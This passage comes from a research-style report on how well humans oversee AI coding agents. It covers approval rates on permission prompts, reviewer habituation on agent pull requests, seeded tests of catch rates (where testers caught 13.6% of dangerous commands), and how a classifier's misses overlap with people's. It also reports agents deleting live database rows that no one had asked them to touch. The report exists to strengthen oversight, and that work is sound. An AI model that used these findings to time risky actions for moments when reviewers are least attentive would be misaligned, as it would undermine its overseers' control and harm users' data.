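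In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of problems correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.86, close to the 0.89 for the weaker reviewer's approval in the earlier calculation.

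*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low, where human judgement was supposed to add the most. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. People adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Likelihood ratio of following |
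|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.86 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.93 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | 1.07 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.91 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.63 |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 77.0% | 61.0% | 0.79 |

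The ratio above 1 would mean that hurried agreement was a slight sign of error, but chance could explain the difference between the timed and untimed groups. The participants were also answering questions with an adviser's help rather than authorising actions, and the rates from Shaw and Nave cover only problems where someone chose to open the chat. Even so, most of these acceptances would barely change an estimate of whether the advice was right.

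Doctors are vulnerable to the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and half the cases had no planted error, so the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who read it was probably larger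 than this average difference.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

A person can also read the evidence correctly and still follow the machine, in which case better information would not help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, who are doctors in specialist training, on breast images shown with AI estimates of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, residents who had still put the image in the correct category changed their plan for the patient to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. The opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%.

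Some evidence suggests that people do not always stop checking. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on images that either an AI or another person had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Having to make their own judgement may have kept the radiologists from deferring to the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%). *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found that notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who did not. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

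### When not checking makes sense

Someone who accepts nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right may be making a sensible trade-off, because checking takes time. Skitka's students did better overall with an imperfect aid, and Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. Even so, these experiments mostly treat following wrong advice as a failure of judgement.

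In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when checking a draft is worthwhile. The draft contains nine figures that each take three minutes to look up, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to fix. A full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error in the draft is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

Approving a single command is more like checking one figure. If a three-minute check is certain to reveal a fault that would waste ten hours, checking is worthwhile when the risk of a fault is above 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, so a programmer facing a 1% risk should check. But if the programmer would recognise the fault only 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 2.5%, and skipping the check becomes reasonable. Poor prompts can therefore discourage even people who are willing to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a related point about companies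 that adopt AI tools. Reviewing every output is worthwhile where checking costs much less than producing the work, but not where it costs nearly as much as making the decision.

Lijo also models checking as a search that takes an average of five minutes to find a fault. If a fault takes ten minutes to repair when the reviewer finds it and ten hours when they don't, checking saves time only above an error rate of about 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and checks optimally will let through faults at that same 0.85% rate, no matter how far the drafts' error rate exceeds it. Improving the AI shortens the checking but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

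In the same model, underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A person who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are may save about 12 minutes of visible work per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra faults are counted. A person who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not people. A reviewer model that was told the error rate was 3%, when it was really 30%, let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. When it was told the true rate, it let none through.

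If people skip checks to save effort, and do so sensibly, they should check more when the stakes rise or when they learn that errors are common. Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, which fits the economic explanation. But people still followed more than half of the wrong advice, even though the feedback regularly showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Because the payment and the feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped.

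Confidence is another way to tell whether people skip checks to save effort or out of complacency. A person who has deliberately skipped a check should know they are relying on the system's record. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. Confidence also did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. This looks more like complacency than a deliberate decision to save effort.

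Skipping the check can also make sense for the programmer but be bad for the team when a mistake would affect someone else. If a deleted branch belongs to a colleague, the programmer saves three minutes and the colleague loses the ten hours.

A reviewer who approves an action because of the agent's track record gives the agent no new evidence about that action, whether skipping the check was sensible or careless. The reason for skipping it matters more for what the agent does next. If the agent warns that a deletion is unusually risky, a reviewer who was sensibly saving time should respond by checking it, while a complacent one may approve it as before.

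### Where a yes is weakest

Applying these findings to permission prompts involves some guesswork, since the people in the experiments were using flight simulators, reading scans and solving puzzles. The simulator results suggest that after about 20 minutes of steady work, a yes becomes weaker evidence that the person checked, if they also have other tasks. A yes from someone who is only watching the agent may remain good evidence for longer.

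How carefully a person checks a proposal should also depend on the agent's recent history. After two hundred good proposals, a reviewer probably no longer expects to find a fault when the first bad one arrives. If they do find it, their next few approvals should be more informative, though they will probably also reject more good proposals. Because a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Adding a second reviewer may not make up for this, especially if that person sees the same summary after the same run of good proposals.

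A reply should be weaker evidence of oversight when the request is repetitive. A reviewer will probably pay less attention to the tenth request to run nearly the same command, arriving with four others, than to an unfamiliar request on its own. Approval should also be weaker evidence when the request is hard to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted AI answers more often when a language model supplied an explanation, and they also relied more on answers that were lists or summaries, which are harder to verify than a single fact. If an agent fluently explains why fourteen branches are safe to delete, the reviewer might approve sooner without being any more likely to notice that one of them is unsafe.

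An approval is probably least informative about whatever the agent left out, because omission errors persisted even after training. Some of the residents read an image correctly but still followed the wrong risk estimate, which suggests that an agent should consider the whole reply, not just its final word. If a programmer answers "that third one looks recent, but ok", the remark about the third branch may be better evidence of the programmer's judgment than the "ok".

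## How people answer coding agents in practice

Companies that make coding agents can count how often users say yes to the agents' proposals, and public code repositories record how developers respond to agents' finished work. These records cover far more people than the experiments on automation do, and the people in them are doing their own work. But nobody has gone through the records and marked which proposals were bad, so researchers can use them to see that people's answers change, but not to measure how many faults people catch.

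### Approvals and the prompts people skip

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, its figure was 97%. The company did not say which users or months either figure covers, and people may not have become more willing to approve prompts. In the meantime, some users had moved to auto mode and others had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, so the 97% covers only the prompts that still reached a person.

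An allow-rule makes the harness run matching commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one approving every command that starts with `python`. Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can also delete files. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote rules for shell commands had at least one this broad.

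Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Commands that run without a prompt get no human reply, so a harness that logged them as "approved" would overcount human approvals.

Some of this may be a reaction to prompts that give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 user reports by cause. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. An example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

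Writing rules in advance does not necessarily lead to more careful decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than either human approval of each action or review by a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

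Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. All of these habits are compatible with a 97% approval rate.

In the survey, about 77% of people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. An "ok" to a deletion may therefore be better evidence of careful review than an "ok" to reading a file. But these figures are self-reported, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

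Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode. Still, manual approval did not stop the harm in that 6.3%, because either a person or an allow-rule had approved the action.

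### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and about 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap may arise because a plan covers many actions. Someone who rejected a random 3% of commands would reject at least one in a batch of sixteen about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16), so the higher rate does not prove that people examine each part of a plan more closely.

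Rejecting a plan also often signals milder disagreement than rejecting a command. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose users can only approve a plan or ask for a revision. Someone who likes nearly all of the plan but wants one more test has to ask for a revision, which could be logged as a rejection.

People probably have more to say about plans than about permission prompts, too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses a model to identify who made each important decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts usually concern execution decisions, which users mostly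 leave to the agent.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers very little.

A reply to a plan does not guarantee that the person read it carefully. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One would read at most a page. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. That is a reasonable way to work, but it makes the plan's approval weak evidence. Felder and colleagues also cite HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan listing the files it will change. In deployment, engineers approved 82% of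 its plans, so the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code does not apply to every system.

If plans do get more scrutiny, it probably falls mostly on whether the agent has understood the task, as it did among these practitioners.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also interrupt an agent when it hasn't asked them anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users did this more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Use of full auto-approval also rose, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by about 750 sessions.

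Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' oversight strategy. A user who is asked to approve every action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Without prompts, the user has to notice a problem unaided and stop the agent. That takes more attention than pressing Enter, so an interruption is better evidence than a bare approval that someone was watching.

Only some interruptions are corrections. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

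There are other reasons for caution. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users' behaviour partly reflected the default setting. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start. Some interruptions may also replace rejections that the same people would once have made at an approval prompt.

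Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in interruptions is therefore good evidence that some experienced users still supervise, but it doesn't show that they catch more faults. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

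Silence during an auto-approved session is hard for an agent to interpret, because the user could be following every step or away from the computer. An interruption can limit the damage from a bad edit, which the user can undo, but it may come too late for a deletion. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Watching and interrupting may work well for most of the others, but a person needs to check the irreversible ones before the agent proceeds.

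### Reviewers who approve more over time

The most detailed evidence on how individual reviewers change comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before they enter a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests to popular public GitHub repositories. They analysed 11,429 reviews, spanning about seven months, by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

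They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. To trace the change in more detail, they also divided each person's reviews into tenths and pooled them across reviewers.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
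| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |

The median reviewer contributed 17 reviews, fewer than two per tenth, so the 6.7-point rise between halves is a steadier measure than the 14.5-point rise between tenths. Only about 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

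These approval rates look low beside Claude Code's 97% because a GitHub reviewer can comment without approving or requesting changes. Comment-only reviews made up about 61% of the first tenth and 52% of the last. Most of the rise in approvals therefore came from a fall in comment-only reviews, and the rest from a fall in requests for changes. Fewer review rounds could raise the approval rate even if every pull request still ended in approval. For example, a reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three, compared with one in two for a reviewer who comments only once before approving.

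To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% versus 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. The gap was wider in July, but the sample for that month had only 207 reviews of human code.

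This makes a general decline in standards unlikely. But the comparison uses monthly averages and doesn't track the same people reviewing both kinds of code over time. The work may also have changed. If developers were handing simpler tasks to agents, the code they still wrote themselves would have become harder to approve.

### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserves more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or repeated good experiences may have made approval habitual. They favour habituation under a growing workload, largely because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would have approved more while inspecting the code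 just as closely.

The comments are weaker evidence than this suggests. A careful reviewer writes fewer comments when there is less to correct, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The comment count also falls automatically when approvals replace comment-only reviews, because comment-only reviews normally contain comments and approvals need not.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, since better agents would presumably raise approvals for everyone over time. Experience predicted approval, and the date contributed little. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, and 17 reviews is a small sample for separating the two effects. They found no decrease in pull request size that would make later ones easier to approve, though size is an unreliable measure of difficulty.

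Other studies offer some support for trusting agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced such bugs fell between the second and third quarters of the projects' development, although the effect was small and merge rates showed no significant trend. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the AIDev data to measure how often developers reversed a change within 90 days of merging it. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people, 12.5% for GitHub Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. Reviewers who at first distrusted all agents may have had good reason to trust Codex more, but much less reason to trust Devin more. These rates are averages over the whole period, so they cannot show whether any agent improved.

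One repository shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Early in the project, a reviewer asked Devin for several revisions and had to tell it twice to leave a file alone. Later, after another of Devin's pull requests had passed 13 of 15 automated checks, the same reviewer approved it with little discussion. The record does not show whether the reviewer had learned what Devin could do, Devin had improved, or the reviewer had begun checking less carefully.

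The workload explanation has stronger support from a company that set out to double the number of pull requests it merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

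From that pattern, people seem to have a fixed amount of time for careful review and approve the rest without it, rather than care less about code because AI wrote it. After controlling for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than others. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly over the period, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects never lead to a reversal.

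A backlog would also explain why the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* took longer while commenting less. The 13.5 hours run from when the pull request was opened to when it was reviewed, so they include the time it spent waiting. But Yu and colleagues did not measure how much other work each reviewer had, and they found no significant link between longer waits and approval.

Habituation should make people less careful even when they have plenty of time. Some practitioners describe something like this with permission prompts. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees worried about the prompts at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Habituation may well have affected the 400 reviewers too. To separate its effect from that of workload, researchers would need to follow people whose experience grew while their workload stayed the same.

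A later study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found what looks like the opposite trend. Over half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written code. Both results can be true, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes more lenient. The periods studied also barely overlap, since the AIDev data end in July 2025.

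In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues, who found that people reviewing agents' pull requests were often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code.

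The largest gap, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Approvals and rejections cannot substitute for one. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a successful merge does not reliably indicate good code. Rejections are no more dependable. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests in a study by Peralta and colleagues reflected a clear failure by the agent. A better test would have fresh reviewers judge early and late pull requests without knowing when the agents wrote them or what the original reviewers had decided. If the later code were no better, justified trust would be a poor explanation for the extra approvals.

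## Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors

In a seeded test of a reviewer's catch rate, someone plants a few proposals that are visibly wrong but harmless to approve, and counts how many the reviewer rejects or questions.

### How a seeded test works

The first step is to write proposals with a fault that a careful reader could find from the prompt alone. For the programmer cleaning up old branches, one such proposal might be a command that also deletes the project's main branch. If finding the fault requires facts that the prompt leaves out, missing it isn't evidence that the reviewer was careless.

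Next, the harness has to ensure that approving a planted command can't do any damage. It can show the planted command, record the reply, discard the command and then show the real prompt. A "yes" to the planted command shouldn't count as permission for the real one, which the programmer has not yet seen. The harness also needs to ignore a click on "don't ask again", which would otherwise create an allow-rule for a dangerous command.

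The harness inserts the planted prompts at random points and a chosen rate, such as one in a hundred. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) suggests planting proposals of ambiguous scope as well as prohibited ones, and recording the reviewer's correct rejections, decision time and workload. An ambiguous proposal might leave out whether the branches are local or remote, and the reviewer would catch it by asking. Afterwards, the organiser tells the reviewer which prompts were tests. The estimated catch rate is the number caught divided by the number planted.

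A good test also includes harmless commands that look alarming, so that it doesn't reward suspicion alone.

The measured catch rate also depends on which faults are planted. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would expose the defect, or misread the evidence when they had it. A test that planted only disk-wiping commands would probably overestimate how often the same reviewers catch a plausible command with the wrong target.

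*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeded tests, in which the companies that build the most advanced AI would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their internal agents' work. They would then measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US clinical laboratories must already take a similar test, in which they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the people who review what the AI companies' monitors flag.

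### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic has published a seeded test of permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

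Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With the 3% false-rejection rate used earlier, an approval early in a session would lower a 1% risk to about 0.86%, and a late one only to 0.98%. Even the late reduction may be overstated, because people may reject a prompt for other reasons, such as a change of mind about the task. If the testers did so 3% of the time, more than half of the late catches could have been unrelated to danger. Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so this background rate can't be subtracted. It also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier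 would have blocked, so the comparison between 13.6% and 89% covers only catches.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The classifier therefore missed 116 commands, and people caught about 5% of those. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. Some commands apparently look innocent to both, so 13.6% is probably too high a catch rate for prompts that a classifier has already passed.

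The 13.6% figure has several limitations. The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer whose own work is at risk might look harder. Unfamiliar code also makes it difficult to judge whether a file matters, although a clearly dangerous command should stand out anywhere. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had an interest in showing that people do badly without it. It would help a good deal if an outside group repeated the study with commands it chose itself.

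Each session contained only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. That comparison needs extra caution because the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

None of this seems likely to overturn the main result. The sample of testers is large enough that, allowing only for chance, the group's true catch rate is between about 12% and 16%. If programmers working on their own projects caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss about 59% of them.

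### How many tests are enough

Planting one command per person gives the group's average catch rate, which may be far from any one reviewer's rate. To estimate a particular person's rate, the harness has to test that person many times.

Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted commands, or 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard method, treats a true catch rate *c* as plausible if it differs from 15% by no more than 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/20). The plausible rates run from about 5% to 36%, so the reviewer could be missing nearly all such commands or catching about a third of them. A reviewer with a true rate of 13.6% would have about a 5% chance of catching none of the 20.

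Narrowing the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 50 tests, and narrowing it to five takes nearly 200. If one prompt in 50 is a test and the reviewer answers 100 prompts a day, 20 tests take ten working days and 200 tests take 100 days. By then the reviewer's habits may have changed. These figures also hold only if the tests are independent. If a person's attention stays high or low for a whole session, ten tests in one session provide less information than ten spread over ten sessions.

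An agent may only need to know whether a reviewer catches most errors or few of them, which takes far fewer tests. Five planted commands are usually enough to distinguish a reviewer with a 90% catch rate from one with a 13.6% catch rate. The first will catch at least four of the five about 92% of the time, while the second will do so less than 0.2% of the time.

### Airport screeners

Airports test screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it at checkpoints (Route Fifty, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*).

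Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Airports usually project a fictional threat onto 1% to 4% of bags, and this one did so for 2.9%. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fictional item. A harness should likewise show the real prompt after a planted one.

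Buser and colleagues examined how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but decisions with consequences for an individual need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and 357 would have given 0.9. By the last half-year, these figures had risen to 189 and 728, because most screeners were scoring near the top and so differed less. People who approve agents' commands may differ more than certified screeners do, so fewer tests might be enough to rank them. But if an employer disciplined someone over their results on 20 planted prompts, the decision would be based mostly on chance.

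The scores predict performance on real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item. But screeners scored higher on average on the projected images than on the covert tests, so a screener who spots 90% of projected threats will probably spot fewer than 90% of real ones.

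One reason is that planted test items can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Some screeners mentioned a gun placed on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. If screeners learn to look for such flaws, they may score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, a programmer could learn that planted commands always mention a folder that doesn't exist in the project.

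At the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues worked, screeners spotted 88% of the projected threats, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Projection doesn't explain all of that difference. Screeners only inspect images while at the machine, usually rotate to another position after about 20 minutes, and have trained on the kinds of objects they are looking for. A permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else. Even trained screeners tire, however. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of projection data in which detection fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then declined faster as the shift went on.

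### How testing changes the reviewer

Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images to change how screeners behave, because screeners easily miss threats they rarely see. That effect is a problem for someone who only wants to measure vigilance. If 1% of an agent's real proposals are bad and the harness plants another 4%, the reviewer works in a session where about 5% of proposals are bad and probably looks harder than usual. The measured catch rate would be right if the tests continued, but too high if they stopped.

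Telling a programmer that they just approved a planted deletion will probably make them read the next few prompts closely, so their replies to those prompts no longer represent normal behaviour. Anthropic avoided this by planting only one command per person. A harness that follows one reviewer over time has to keep the tests rare, and its results will still be somewhat distorted.

Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Yet secret testing is hard to justify outside a study that people have agreed to join. A workable compromise is telling users in advance that tests will happen, without saying when, and revealing each test soon after the reply. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study worked under similar terms. Users should also know who will see their results, and customers,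 unlike employees, should be able to opt out.

If the agent itself proposed a destructive command as a test, the user could no longer assume its proposals were sincere and might take any later mistake for another test. The harness can instead present the test as its own, without involving the agent.

Users may also learn that planted commands never run. Someone who mistakes a real deletion for a test may then approve it to see what happens. Similarly, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that its image contained no test. Covert tests with real objects guard against this mistake, but there is no equally safe equivalent for a live database.

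### Estimating a catch rate without known answers

When seeded tests are impractical, researchers can try to infer each reviewer's error rates from how several reviewers answered the same proposals. Statisticians have done this since 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a model for it. Much of the later research concerns crowds of people paid to label images, some of whom, like some reviewers, answer without looking.

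*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) sets out the model, which treats every proposal as truly good or truly bad. Each reviewer has a fixed catch rate and a fixed false-rejection rate. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that among good proposals, and likewise among bad ones, one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

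An algorithm then starts by using the share of reviewers who rejected a proposal as the probability that the proposal is bad. From these probabilities it estimates the base rate and each reviewer's two rates. It uses those rates to revise the probabilities, giving more weight to reviewers who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Catch rates can be estimated from how much more often reviewers reject the same item than chance would produce. If *p* is the base rate of errors, and two reviewers have catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ and false-rejection rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the excess of joint rejections is *p*(1 − *p*)(*c*₁ − *f*₁)(*c*₂ − *f*₂). Three reviewers give seven independent frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns (the base rate and two rates per reviewer). Two reviewers give only three frequencies for five unknowns, so the model needs outside data.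 *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, and anchored the estimates with 400 items that people had already labelled.

Raykar and Yu define a spammer score as the squared difference between the two rates, (*c* − *f*)². A perfect reviewer scores 1, and anyone whose answers do not depend on the case scores 0, whether they approve everything, reject everything or toss a coin. The reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate and 3% false-rejection rate scores about 0.01, and the one with the 90% catch rate scores about 0.76.

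When 1% of proposals are bad, plain accuracy would rank a person who approves everything above the reviewer who catches 90% of bad proposals. The first is right 99% of the time, while the second is right only 96.9% of the time because they also reject some good proposals.

Conditional independence is a strong assumption for people who read the same prompt. Anthropic's study allows a rare direct check because every planted command was dangerous, and the testers' misses were not independent of the classifier's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example of three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence counts their agreement as separate evidence and chooses the wrong answer, even when it has the correct error rates for each judge. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026),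 Dawid and Skene's method cannot recover exact error rates without the independence assumption, and the data can provide only a range.

### Two people who approve everything

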